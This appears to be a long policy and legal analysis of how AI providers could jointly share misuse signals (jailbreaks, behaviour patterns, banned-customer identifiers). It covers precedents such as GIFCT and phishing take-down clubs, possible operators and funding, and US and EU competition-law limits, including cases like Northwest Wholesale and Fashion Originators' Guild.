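SORBS, an Australian spam blocklist, had free hosting from the University of Queensland until 2009. Its founder, Michelle Sullivan, sold it to GFI Software, and it later passed to Proofpoint, which sells email security. In June 2024 Proofpoint emptied the lists and shut the service down. Mail servers that still queried SORBS stopped finding matches, which was much better than the closures in which an operator listed every address on the internet.

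The two long-lived services, Safe Browsing and Spamhaus, have steady funding. Google needs Safe Browsing's lists for its own products. Spamhaus sells data to mail providers, who lose customers if the data blocks real mail, so it has a financial reason to be accurate. But the people it lists aren't its customers. An AI service funded by its members wouldn't be paid by the people it lists either, so the members should commit money for appeals before a case arises that they would prefer not to hear.

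A change of owner matters more when the list is about people. When Cisco bought OpenDNS, it acquired a list of web addresses that anybody could already download. A company that bought a list of banned AI customers would get far more sensitive data. The founding contract should forbid any sale of personal data and require the key holder to destroy the key if the operator closes or changes hands, so that old copies of the list become useless.

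### What went wrong at GIFCT

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs the best-known list that competing technology companies own together. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the list in 2016 and founded GIFCT the following year. When one member finds a terrorist video, it adds the video's hash to the list, and the other members can use the hash to search their own services for copies.

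Outsiders couldn't see the videos behind the hashes or the reasons each hash was added. Civil liberties groups feared that the companies would delete news footage and evidence of war crimes along with the propaganda, and that nobody outside would notice. In 2020 the legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels". The early categories also relied heavily on a United Nations sanctions list dominated by Islamist groups, so they covered far-right violence poorly.

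After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the companies turned GIFCT into a non-profit with its own director and staff, and gave it an advisory committee of officials, academics and campaigners. GIFCT published transparency reports, commissioned a human rights review from BSR (which later assessed Lantern) and widened its categories in 2021. But the committee had no power to make decisions, and the founding companies stayed on the board.

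A transparency report that gives the number of hashes in a database can't show whether they belong there, so someone independent has to look at the material itself. AI providers would need to give an auditor access to the evidence from the start, and give some board votes to people who don't work for a member.

### Why a good detector might refuse to share

Free-riding means using what others contribute while contributing little oneself. Suppose an AI provider could spend $1 million on better detection of romance scammers. This would save it $600,000 and, if it shared what it found, save four other providers $200,000 each. The five would save $1.4 million in total, but the first provider would lose $400,000, so it wouldn't invest. If the others gave it three quarters of their savings, it would gain $200,000.

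Sharing can also make things worse. A provider that would have paid for its own detection may decide to wait for somebody else's.

In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore describes an objection to forced sharing from Eric Olson of the take-down company Cyveillance. Olson's main argument was that competition makes these companies invest in finding more phishing sites. A bank would have no reason to pay more for the best feed if every company had it. Moran and Moore's *The Phish Market Protocol* reports that the companies also worried that rivals would use the feeds to poach their clients. Most would have preferred banks to hire several take-down companies at once, which would have closed some gaps in coverage but cost the banks more.

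Moore had some sympathy with the concern about free-riding, but he cited research suggesting that it wouldn't drive out all the best companies. He also pointed out that competition without sharing had roughly doubled the lifetimes of phishing sites. The abstract of his paper with Clayton, which CircleID (2008) reprinted, contrasts take-down companies with the antivirus industry, where sharing is normal even though antivirus companies also sell detection.

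Olson's objection seems weaker for AI providers. Cyveillance sold its detection, while OpenAI and Google sell access to models and would have to look for misuse even if nobody shared. Some free-riding is also harmless. A start-up with two safety staff will never contribute much, but the other members still benefit if a fraudster they have banned can't move to the start-up's service.

### A finder's fee

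Moore proposed a club in which companies that receive more than they give pay the others. Each take-down company would send its whole feed of phishing site addresses to a trusted third party, such as the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which would record who sent each address and when, then pass the combined feed to every member at once. Members would pick out the sites that imitate their own clients and do the expensive work of checking and removing them. An auditor would periodically tally how much each member had helped the others.

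In Moore's example, two companies each protect one bank, and 500 phishing sites imitate each bank:

| | Sites it finds for its own bank | Sites it missed that the other company supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Company X | 400 | 100 |
| Company Y | 300 | 200 |

Y has received 200 useful addresses and supplied 100, so it pays X for the difference. At a hypothetical $50 per address, Y owes $5,000. Y can reduce the bill by finding more of its own bank's sites or more of X's, so free-riding costs it money.

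The scheme would also have given the stronger company in Moore and Clayton's data a reason to take part. If A and B had each supplied everything the other missed in late 2007 (2,219 sites for A's banks and 115 for B's), A would have owed B for about 2,100 sites in a single quarter. (The real figure would be lower, because some of those sites came from other feeds.)

However, a fee gives companies a reason to cheat. Y could take an address from the combined feed and claim that it was about to report the same one. Moore's answer was to plant a few fake addresses that appear only in the combined feed. If Y claims to have found one of these independently, Y must have copied it. If 1% of the entries are planted, a company that falsely claims 100 random entries has a 63% chance of claiming at least one fake, and with 300 entries the chance is 95%. The fake addresses have to be convincing, because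 Y may visit each page before claiming it.

An employee of the take-down company PhishLabs commented that this kind of cheating wouldn't work anyway, because the third party knows who submitted each address first. That is true if only the first report counts. The plants are useful if the club also wants to credit a company that honestly finds a site an hour later.

Other commenters on Moore's post described ways to cheat that timestamps wouldn't catch. A company could build fake phishing sites aimed at a rival's bank, then report them and collect the fee. It could also submit every address in its spam, hoping some were phishing. A penalty for a high error rate would discourage the second trick. Moore relied on a clever auditor and basic trust between members to deal with the first.

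Some companies also couldn't share everything they had. The PhishLabs employee explained that internet providers often supply spam data on condition that the take-down company doesn't pass it on. AI providers may find similar conditions in their contracts with business customers or threat-data vendors, and should check these contracts before promising a complete feed.

### Trading without revealing the feeds

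Moore's club requires a third party that everyone trusts with their feeds and client lists. In 2010 Moran and Moore proposed a way to do without one. Their Phish Market protocol has four aims:

- The buyer receives only addresses that imitate its own clients.
- The seller doesn't learn which addresses the buyer took.
- Both sides get a reliable count of the addresses sold.
- The count leaves out addresses the buyer already had.

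The hard part is the last aim, because the buyer has to prove that it already knew an address without revealing which address it means. The protocol does this roughly as follows:

1. The buyer seals a list of every address it already knows, so that it can't add to the list later.
2. The seller offers an address and names the bank it imitates. The buyer secretly takes either the address or a digital key that lets it fake a proof. It already holds one such key.
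3. The buyer sends an encrypted payment, which is either 1 or 0.
4. The buyer then gives two proofs, that the payment is 1 and that it already knew the address. Each key can fake only one of them.
5. After many rounds the seller adds up the encrypted payments, and the buyer reveals only the total.

If the buyer didn't want the address, it has two keys, so it can pay 0 and fake both the proof of payment and the proof that it already knew the address. If it took an address it already knew, it has one key, which it uses to fake the proof of payment, and it proves its earlier knowledge honestly. If it took a new address, it must use its one key to fake the proof of earlier knowledge, so it has to pay. The seller can't tell the three cases apart.

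Moran and Moore tested the protocol with real feeds from two take-down companies, covering two weeks in April 2009. Sharing an address took five seconds on average, which hardly matters when a site stays up for days. The protocol can't stop a seller from sending useless addresses, although a buyer can offer less or leave. The total payment can also reveal a buyer's client. If a seller offers only phishing addresses for one bank all month and then receives a payment, it knows that the buyer works for that bank.

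The method needs a label that tells the buyer whether an item is relevant without revealing the item. For a phishing site, the label can be the name of the bank it imitates. A banned AI customer has no such label, because only the customer's identity makes the signal relevant to another provider, and that identity has to be protected. Private set intersection suits that problem better. Behaviour patterns do have usable labels, such as "distillation" or "fake dating profiles", so the method could work for them, and a provider might well want to hide which kinds of misuse it struggles to detect. For a dozen members, though, a trusted operator would be much simpler.

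Finder's fees are less suitable for reports of AI accounts than for reports of phishing sites. An auditor can visit a phishing site, see which bank it imitates and look up when each company reported it. But only the provider that receives a signal about an account can find out whether it was useful, and that provider would owe the fee if it said yes. The fee would also reward members for accusing more people. A service could reasonably pay for jailbreaks and behaviour patterns, which the recipient can test, but it shouldn't pay for reports of individual accounts.

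Planted entries remain useful even without a fee. An auditor could add an invented customer's email address to the shared list, open an account with it at each member and use the account for ordinary questions. If a member closes the account, it is banning people solely because they match an entry. Kaspersky caught rivals copying its detections in much the same way, by flagging ten harmless files.

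### Who could run it for AI providers

The quickest option is to use the Frontier Model Forum, which already has a sharing agreement and supporting legal arrangements. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, describes the Forum he directs as an industry-supported non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. He is probably right about jailbreaks and behaviour patterns.

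The Frontier Model Forum's membership is too narrow. The US agencies' advisory on distillation names xAI among the targets, but xAI isn't a member. The Forum's planned pilot with non-members would help. A harder problem is that the Forum is a business association supported by large AI developers, so a customer wrongly listed by one of them would have little reason to trust the Forum's verdict.

Governments have money and legal powers, and the United States has already built a clearing house for software vulnerabilities. The White House launched it, under the name Gold Eagle, in July 2026, following an executive order signed on 2 June (White House, 2026). Gold Eagle collects reports of vulnerabilities, many of them found by AI, and coordinates the fixes. These reports are about programs, so Gold Eagle doesn't have to decide whether a person is guilty of anything. It would need very different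 rules to handle reports about banned customers.

Gold Eagle's organisation is also unsettled. At launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). By September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) named the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War as Gold Eagle's managers, but still advised companies to check what liability and confidentiality protection they would have. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

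A planned government centre for sharing information about AI security, the AI-ISAC, would suit this purpose better. The White House called for it in July 2025. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a CISA official, said that agencies were reviewing a draft memo but that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel it needed a separate group. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that the new centre isn't needed because existing centres already share this information. IT-ISAC is one of those centres, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument holds fairly well for malware and phishing, and less well for misuse that only an AI provider can see.

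CISA already accepts voluntary reports about AI security, including from organisations that aren't its partners. But its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) excludes risks to human life, health and property, so it doesn't cover a customer planning violence.

Any government operator brings two further risks. One is that its support can disappear. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security suspended funding that Congress had required for the centre serving state and local governments, according to a letter published by Senate Democrats. Gold Eagle depends on a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat data, The Record reported, and that law was close to expiring in mid-November 2026 (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026)). Geller reported in October that CISA had no visible role in the government's newest AI security project (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership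 challenges* (2026)).

The other risk is that the operator has power over the members. The Record reports that the administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline in 2026 over security worries and relaxed the order weeks later. A provider in that position may find it hard to refuse a request for customer data. Customers might also reasonably object to a government register of people banned from AI models, even if it contained only hashes.

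One dominant provider could instead run the service for everyone, as Google does with Safe Browsing. This would be cheap and fast, and it works for web addresses because nobody has to tell Google anything about their customers. It would be a poor arrangement for accounts, because Anthropic, for example, is unlikely to want Google deciding which of Anthropic's customers deserve suspicion.

The remaining option for the sensitive signals is a new non-profit, which would take longer to set up and would need a reliable income. A recent proposal shows some interest in neutral bodies. In August 2026 an alliance led by the chipmaker NVIDIA published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (Linux Foundation, 2026) compares it to the NASA system through which aviation staff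 report safety problems. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), and under the draft no single vendor could control the findings. SAFE would study failures of AI systems without assigning blame, so it isn't meant for reports about customers, but its governance rules would be worth copying.

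These operators suit different signals:

| Signal | Operator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses, file hashes, malicious servers | Existing services such as Safe Browsing and Spamhaus | Their current funders |
| Jailbreaks and behaviour patterns | Frontier Model Forum, opened to more companies | Participating companies |
| Email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards | A new non-profit, with a separate key holder | Members, according to revenue |
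| Software vulnerabilities | Gold Eagle | The US government |
| AI security incidents and near misses | SAFE, if it goes ahead | Not yet clear |

The non-profit should come last. If a trial between two providers finds few useful matches, nobody needs to build it.

Suppose the service has 12 members and costs $4 million a year. An equal split would be about $333,000 each, which Google could easily afford but a start-up couldn't. Dues based on revenue would be fairer, but they would make the service depend on its largest members. Capping each member's share of the costs at 25%, giving each member one vote and keeping a year's costs in reserve would limit that dependence.

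The service could also charge a member whenever the outside reviewer overturns one of that member's listings. It shouldn't charge if the member corrects the mistake itself on the first appeal, so that members have a financial reason to admit errors early rather than defend them.

### Who could join

Membership could have tiers. A small developer could receive phishing addresses, jailbreaks and behaviour patterns for a token fee. It should get access to the list of people only if it has staff who can investigate matches and answer appeals, because otherwise it would be tempted to ban everyone on the list.

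A company that runs open-weight models (ones anyone can download) on its own servers has accounts, payment details and often logs, so it can take part like any other provider. A site that only offers the model files for download can't see what people do with them. It could report dangerous or tampered models, but it has nothing to match against a list of customers.

Resellers are a difficult case because some of them serve distillers, but an honest reseller may be the only company that knows which end customer was responsible for a given activity. The service could let a reseller answer questions about its own customers without giving it the list or the behaviour patterns. If a reseller repeatedly failed to identify offenders, members would have good reason to look more closely at its account.

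Non-US companies should face the same conditions as American ones. A European developer such as Mistral and its American counterparts may each have customers the other has banned. Sending DeepSeek a pattern that describes the distillation traffic the agencies attribute to it would make no sense, but sending it the address of a phishing page would do little harm. A rule that excludes companies for specific, documented conduct is easier to defend than one based on nationality, and competition law may also limit how far members can shut out rivals.

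### When the operator competes with the people it lists

Immich, the photo program that Google listed twice, is an alternative to Google Photos. Nothing suggests that this influenced the listings, and Google's software flags many sites that don't compete with Google. But Immich could appeal only to Google, and no outsider could check whether competition had influenced the decisions.

AI providers would face this conflict constantly. When Anthropic reports accounts that it attributes to MiniMax, it accuses a competitor. The accusation may be correct, but it also protects Anthropic's business. Distillation cases therefore need stricter treatment than phishing cases. Members could share the behaviour pattern freely, since each recipient can test it, but a reviewer with no ties to any AI company should approve any listing that names a business or its staff. The operator's employees shouldn't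 hold shares in any member company.

An accounting firm or a university could audit the service, as long as no member chooses or pays its own auditor. The operator could pay the auditor from a fixed part of the dues and change auditors every few years. Someone would also have to write the audit standards. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a standards body for the industry. If those three wrote the standards alone, smaller members and listed customers would have good reason to distrust them.

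For each member, the auditor should publish how many people the member listed, how many appeals it lost and how many of the listed accounts belonged to businesses that sell AI. If a member's listings fell mostly on its competitors, the auditor would know to read the evidence for those listings first. The pattern alone wouldn't prove abuse, since competitors have the strongest motive to distil the member's models.

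## Staying within competition law

An auditor can watch for members that mostly report their rivals. But the service itself is an arrangement among competitors, and competition law (called antitrust law in the US) limits what competitors may do together, even for a good purpose. Members run two main risks.

One competition-law risk is exchanging commercially sensitive information, such as prices, costs, customers or product plans. Companies that know each other's plans can compete less, even without an agreement to do so. Suppose provider A reports a jailbreak and adds that it also works on a cheaper model that A will launch in March. Provider B could then adjust its own prices and launches before the plan is public.

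The other risk is a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. A provider acting alone can normally turn away almost any customer. If provider A bans a customer, she can take her business to provider B, which gives A a reason to be careful about whom it bans. If A and B agree that neither will serve her, A no longer has that reason.

### The rule of reason and per se illegality

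Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, which works roughly like this:

1. The person suing shows that the agreement harms competition in some market, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies show that it also has a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
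3. The person suing can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the benefit in a less harmful way.

A few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal *per se*. Courts condemn these without considering their effects or the companies' reasons, and the Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, whether or not the per se rule applies.

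Only some group boycotts fall under the per se rule. The leading case is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About a hundred office-supply shops jointly owned a wholesaler and expelled one member, Pacific, without a hearing. Pacific believed it was expelled because it also ran its own wholesale business. It could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits, which had worked as a discount. The Supreme Court held that such an expulsion, even without a hearing, is per se illegal only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something firms need in order to compete.

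This is fairly good news for a club that shares misuse signals. A developer that can't join loses some warnings about phishers and jailbreaks, but can probably compete without them. Losing access to every leading AI model would be far more serious.

### What American agencies and Congress allow

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, said they did not think antitrust was or should be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing" (Venable, *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*, 2014). Their main reason was that cyber threat data is highly technical and very different from information about current or future prices and output (Mondaq, *DOJ and FTC issue policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information*). Companies still need safeguards that limit the exchange of competitively sensitive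 information, according to Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014).

The statement is guidance about what the two agencies are likely to do. Venable points out that it provides no protection from liability and no safe harbour, meaning a guarantee that conduct that meets certain conditions is lawful. A private plaintiff can still sue. The agencies also had in mind information such as malware signatures and hostile IP addresses, which is different from a list of people banned for running romance scams with a chatbot.

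AI providers have less general guidance than they would have had a few years ago. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors and did not replace them at the time. Under those guidelines, the agencies normally left a collaboration alone if its members together held no more than 20% of the market. The largest AI providers would probably have exceeded that limit anyway, so they lost little direct protection, but they did lose a detailed account of how the agencies analyse joint projects.

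The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection than the 2014 statement, because it is an actual exemption. Private companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. An indicator can be, for instance, a description of a way to defeat a security control. But several limits in the Act matter for AI misuse:

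- The threat must be to the security of an information system or the data in it. Malware qualifies. A romance scam that deceives people without breaking into anything may not.
- An action that only breaks a consumer's terms of service doesn't count as a threat. Many AI bans are for exactly that.
- The Act doesn't permit boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.
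- Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force under a stopgap measure that lasts until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). It first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November until the end of January, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* President Trump signed a further renewal on 3 February 2026, which applied retroactively from the original expiry date and ran to the end of September (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*).

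Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the cybersecurity information-sharing law through 2035. Associations of infrastructure operators say AI threats make renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul is holding up the extension because he insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

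When the Act lapsed in 2025, Mayer Brown (2025) listed antitrust protection among the protections companies had lost and warned that they might share less. The damage from a lapse is limited because the Act still protects exchanges made while it was in force. But Congress has been renewing the Act for only a few months at a time, so a permanent service should be designed to be lawful under the ordinary rules, with the exemption as additional protection.

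### The European position

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement. If the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, authorities don't have to prove that it had any effect, so this category resembles per se illegality. The companies can still defend themselves under Article 101(3), but they must show that the agreement brings real improvements, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

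The European Commission's current guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the 2023 horizontal guidelines, include a chapter on exchanging information. Pricing intentions, production capacity, commercial strategy and sometimes the features of future products count as sensitive. Sharing them through a third party doesn't avoid the rules, so an unlawful exchange could pass through the operator of a shared service even if the operator isn't an AI company.

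A company can break competition law just by receiving the information. The law presumes that a company which stays in the market takes account of what a rival has told it, unless it openly distances itself. If A's report mentions the March launch, B should tell A and the operator that it doesn't want such information, rather than just ignore the sentence, and should keep a copy of the objection.

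### Sharing a jailbreak technique

Sharing jailbreaks is the easiest to defend of the three kinds of sharing tested here. A jailbreak is technical information about a flaw. If provider A shares one with provider B, B can repair its own model sooner, and it learns nothing about A's prices or customers. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff would struggle to identify any harm to competition. Provider A loses a small advantage when B's model gets safer, but customers are better off.

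The 2015 exemption probably covers sharing a jailbreak that makes a coding agent attack a network. It less clearly covers sharing one that gets a model to explain how to culture a pathogen, because that doesn't threaten an information system. An exchange outside the exemption is subject to the ordinary competition rules and may still be legal.

The legal risk would come from other information that providers share along with a jailbreak. A report should name the technique and the released models it works on, but leave out models that aren't public. The Frontier Model Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, needs more care than jailbreaks do, because reporting that an unreleased model can do something dangerous also tells rivals about a future product. Providers should also avoid agreeing on what happens after the repair. They can warn each other about a flaw, but a promise that none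 of them will release until all have fixed it is an agreement about when products reach the market.

### Sharing identifiers of a fraud ring

The Supreme Court considered information sharing much like this in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers offered contractors a guaranteed price for the cement a particular job required. Some contractors signed such contracts with several manufacturers for the same job, and when the market price rose, they took delivery from all of them and got far more cheap cement than the job needed. The manufacturers used their association to compare and investigate these contracts. They also exchanged information about customers who paid late. The Court found nothing unlawful in companies sharing facts to protect themselves from fraud. It mattered that the manufacturers had no agreement about how to treat late payers,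 so each used its own judgment.

AI providers that share details of a ring running fake dating apps are in much the same position, as long as each one decides for itself what to do.

In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the European Court of Justice held that a shared register of Spanish borrowers' credit histories doesn't in principle restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't tell which lender supplied an entry, and access is offered on non-discriminatory terms. A service run by the leading AI providers would have trouble meeting the first condition because so few companies make the strongest models, which makes it more important to meet the other two.

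The second condition conflicts somewhat with a fair appeal, because Anna needs to know who listed her. The conflict is manageable if members download only the keyed hashes, grades and expiry dates, while the operator keeps the name of the reporting member. B then learns that name only after it finds a match and has to tell Anna.

B would still discover that Anna, or a company, had been A's customer. For a real fraudster this hardly matters, because A doesn't want the customer back. But if A mistakenly listed a large software firm, B's sales staff could use the list to pursue a customer that had just lost its main AI model. That is another reason to show matches only to investigators. Doing so also fits the 2015 Act, which doesn't cover exchanges of customer lists. A list of banned accounts is a small and unusual kind of customer list, but it would look much more like an ordinary one if the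 service sent full names and spending figures.

### Cutting off a rival accused of distillation

Suppose several large American providers conclude that DeepSeek has been distilling their models through fraudulent accounts, and agree that none of them will serve it.

The American precedent that AI providers would most want to distinguish is *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). The Guild's members made women's dresses, and manufacturers of cheaper dresses copied their designs, so the members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 shops signed agreements to cooperate. The Guild kept a register of designs and sent inspectors into shops. Its tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy, and their rulings could be appealed. The Guild also audited its members' books and fined any who supplied a blacklisted shop.

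The Supreme Court held the scheme unlawful. It also upheld the FTC's refusal to hear evidence about how much harm the copying did, because no amount of harm would have justified the boycott. Even if copying designs had been a wrong under every state's law, the manufacturers couldn't have joined together to suppress it this way.

The Guild's register, tribunals and audits are uncomfortably similar to the review, appeals and audits that a good signal-sharing service needs. Those procedures make listings more accurate, but accuracy is not a defence to a claim of an illegal boycott.

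| | The Guild | AI providers acting jointly |
|---|---|---|
| What they are protecting | Designs that the law mostly left open to copying | Model outputs, which copyright may not protect |
| Whom they refuse to supply | Shops that sold copies | The accused developer, and perhaps its resellers |
| Their share of the market | More than 60% of dresses at the expensive end | Probably most of the strongest models |
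| How the copier gets access | By looking at dresses on sale | Through fraudulent accounts |
| What each could do alone | Choose its own customers | Find and ban the accounts |

Fraud is the biggest difference. Nobody has to serve a customer who signs up under a false name, and every provider has its own reason to refuse a company that has deceived it. The American providers' agreement would also target the company accused of the copying, whereas the Guild pressured shops to reach the copyists.

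This helps the providers less than they might hope. The Court in 1941 was willing to assume that copying was wrongful, but this did not change its decision. Under the rule of reason, each provider's ability to ban fraudulent accounts by itself would count against the agreement, because the providers had a less harmful way to protect themselves.

The providers would have a better argument from *Northwest*. A court today might not apply the per se rule unless the boycotters controlled something DeepSeek needs to compete. The providers would say that DeepSeek can train on open models and its own data. DeepSeek could answer by quoting public accusations in which American companies and agencies describe distillation as a very valuable shortcut. Those accusations would make it harder for the providers to argue that losing access to their models would barely hurt DeepSeek.

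How the providers proceed therefore matters a great deal:

- **Sharing a behaviour pattern.** Each provider searches its own logs for the pattern, and bans the accounts that break its rules. This is probably lawful, even if they all end up banning DeepSeek. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone isn't enough to allege an illegal agreement.
- **Agreeing to refuse DeepSeek.** The shared decision replaces each provider's own judgment. The outcome of a lawsuit would be uncertain, and the providers could spend years finding out.
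- **Agreeing to refuse any reseller that also serves DeepSeek.** This is almost the Guild's scheme, and providers shouldn't attempt it. A provider can still drop such a reseller on its own.

Government encouragement wouldn't exempt an agreement from competition law. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends correlating activity across providers, but the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence based on similar encouragement in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). A sanctions order would be different, because each provider would be obeying the law.

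European law is at least as strict. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), three Slovak banks had coordinated to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency-exchange company that competed with them. One bank argued that Akcenta had no licence to operate in Slovakia. The Court of Justice held that this did not affect whether the banks had broken competition law, because enforcing licensing rules was the job of public authorities. The banks could have reported Akcenta to those authorities. AI providers that believe a rival has committed fraud can likewise report it or sue.

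### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

The public debate about antitrust and AI safety that began in the autumn of 2026 focused on whether companies may agree to slow down, and it barely covered misuse signals.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, though OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

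Senators had tried something similar before the essay appeared. According to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), they worked earlier in 2026 to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill.

The reaction was mostly hostile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who as a commissioner had voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines in 2024, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. In his view, regulation would keep new competitors out, while the exemption would let the existing ones coordinate. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

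The administration replied more bluntly, calling the request "moat-digging", or an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, so the two sides may not have been discussing quite the same thing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

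On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is the essay and the public replies to it. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, but the court had not certified a class by early October, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

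Antitrust specialists have been calmer. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities should get special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies. The Chamber doesn't give the number of respondents, so this is a rough indication of expert opinion. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests.

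Sharing misuse signals is much easier to defend than an agreement to slow AI development. A slowdown reduces what customers get, so its supporters have to argue that safety is worth the loss, which is difficult in an American court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. Providers that share phishing addresses or jailbreaks don't need this defence, because sharing improves their products without reducing customers' choices.

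Two lessons from the lawsuit still apply to signal sharing. The subscribers sued within a week, on the basis of an essay and some friendly replies, so providers should expect lawsuits over anything that looks like a joint decision. And a joint ban on DeepSeek would support the accusation that providers are trying to keep out competitors far more than a shared list of fraudsters would. If members want the service to survive, they should keep distillation from becoming its main focus.

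### Safeguards

None of these measures requires a new law:

1. **A narrow purpose.** The founding agreement lists the kinds of misuse and signal that the service covers. Protecting members' market position isn't among them. Adding a new category requires legal review.

2. **No prices or product plans.** Reports use fixed fields where possible, because free text is where somebody mentions the March launch. If dues depend on revenue, an outside accountant collects the figures and tells the operator only what each member owes. The service doesn't publish members' sign-up numbers.

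3. **Independent decisions to act.** The rules can limit what members do with a match, for instance by forbidding suspension without a check of their own records. They must never require anyone to refuse a customer. Members don't ask each other whom they plan to ban, and each one records the evidence behind its own decision. The invented customers that auditors plant on the list are useful here too. If members keep serving them, that is good evidence that a listing isn't a joint ban.

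4. **Open membership criteria.** Any provider can join if it meets published conditions on security, staffing and audits. An applicant that the service rejects gets written reasons and an appeal. This would become more important if the service were so useful that a developer couldn't compete without it, because exclusion would then raise the problem the Court described in *Northwest*.

5. **Counsel and records.** An antitrust lawyer attends meetings between members, approves the agenda and stops discussions that stray. Minutes record what members discussed and why. Without them, a court may have to reconstruct the purpose of the service from stray emails, and some of those will be about beating competitors.

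6. **A business review letter.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would challenge it. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it had no intention of blocking a proposed exchange of cybersecurity information (Nextgov's *Justice, FTC offer new encouragement for information sharing* (2014)). In 2014 it gave a similar answer about TruSTAR, a platform for sharing reports of cyberattacks.

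The department reviews only conduct that hasn't started, so members should apply before the list of people goes live. A favourable letter describes the department's present intentions and doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. It also covers only what the companies disclosed, so the request should describe the awkward parts, such as who sees a match and what happens to accounts that belong to rival developers. In Europe, members can ask the Commission for informal guidance on new legal questions, but the Commission doesn't have to give any, and members remain responsible for their own assessment.

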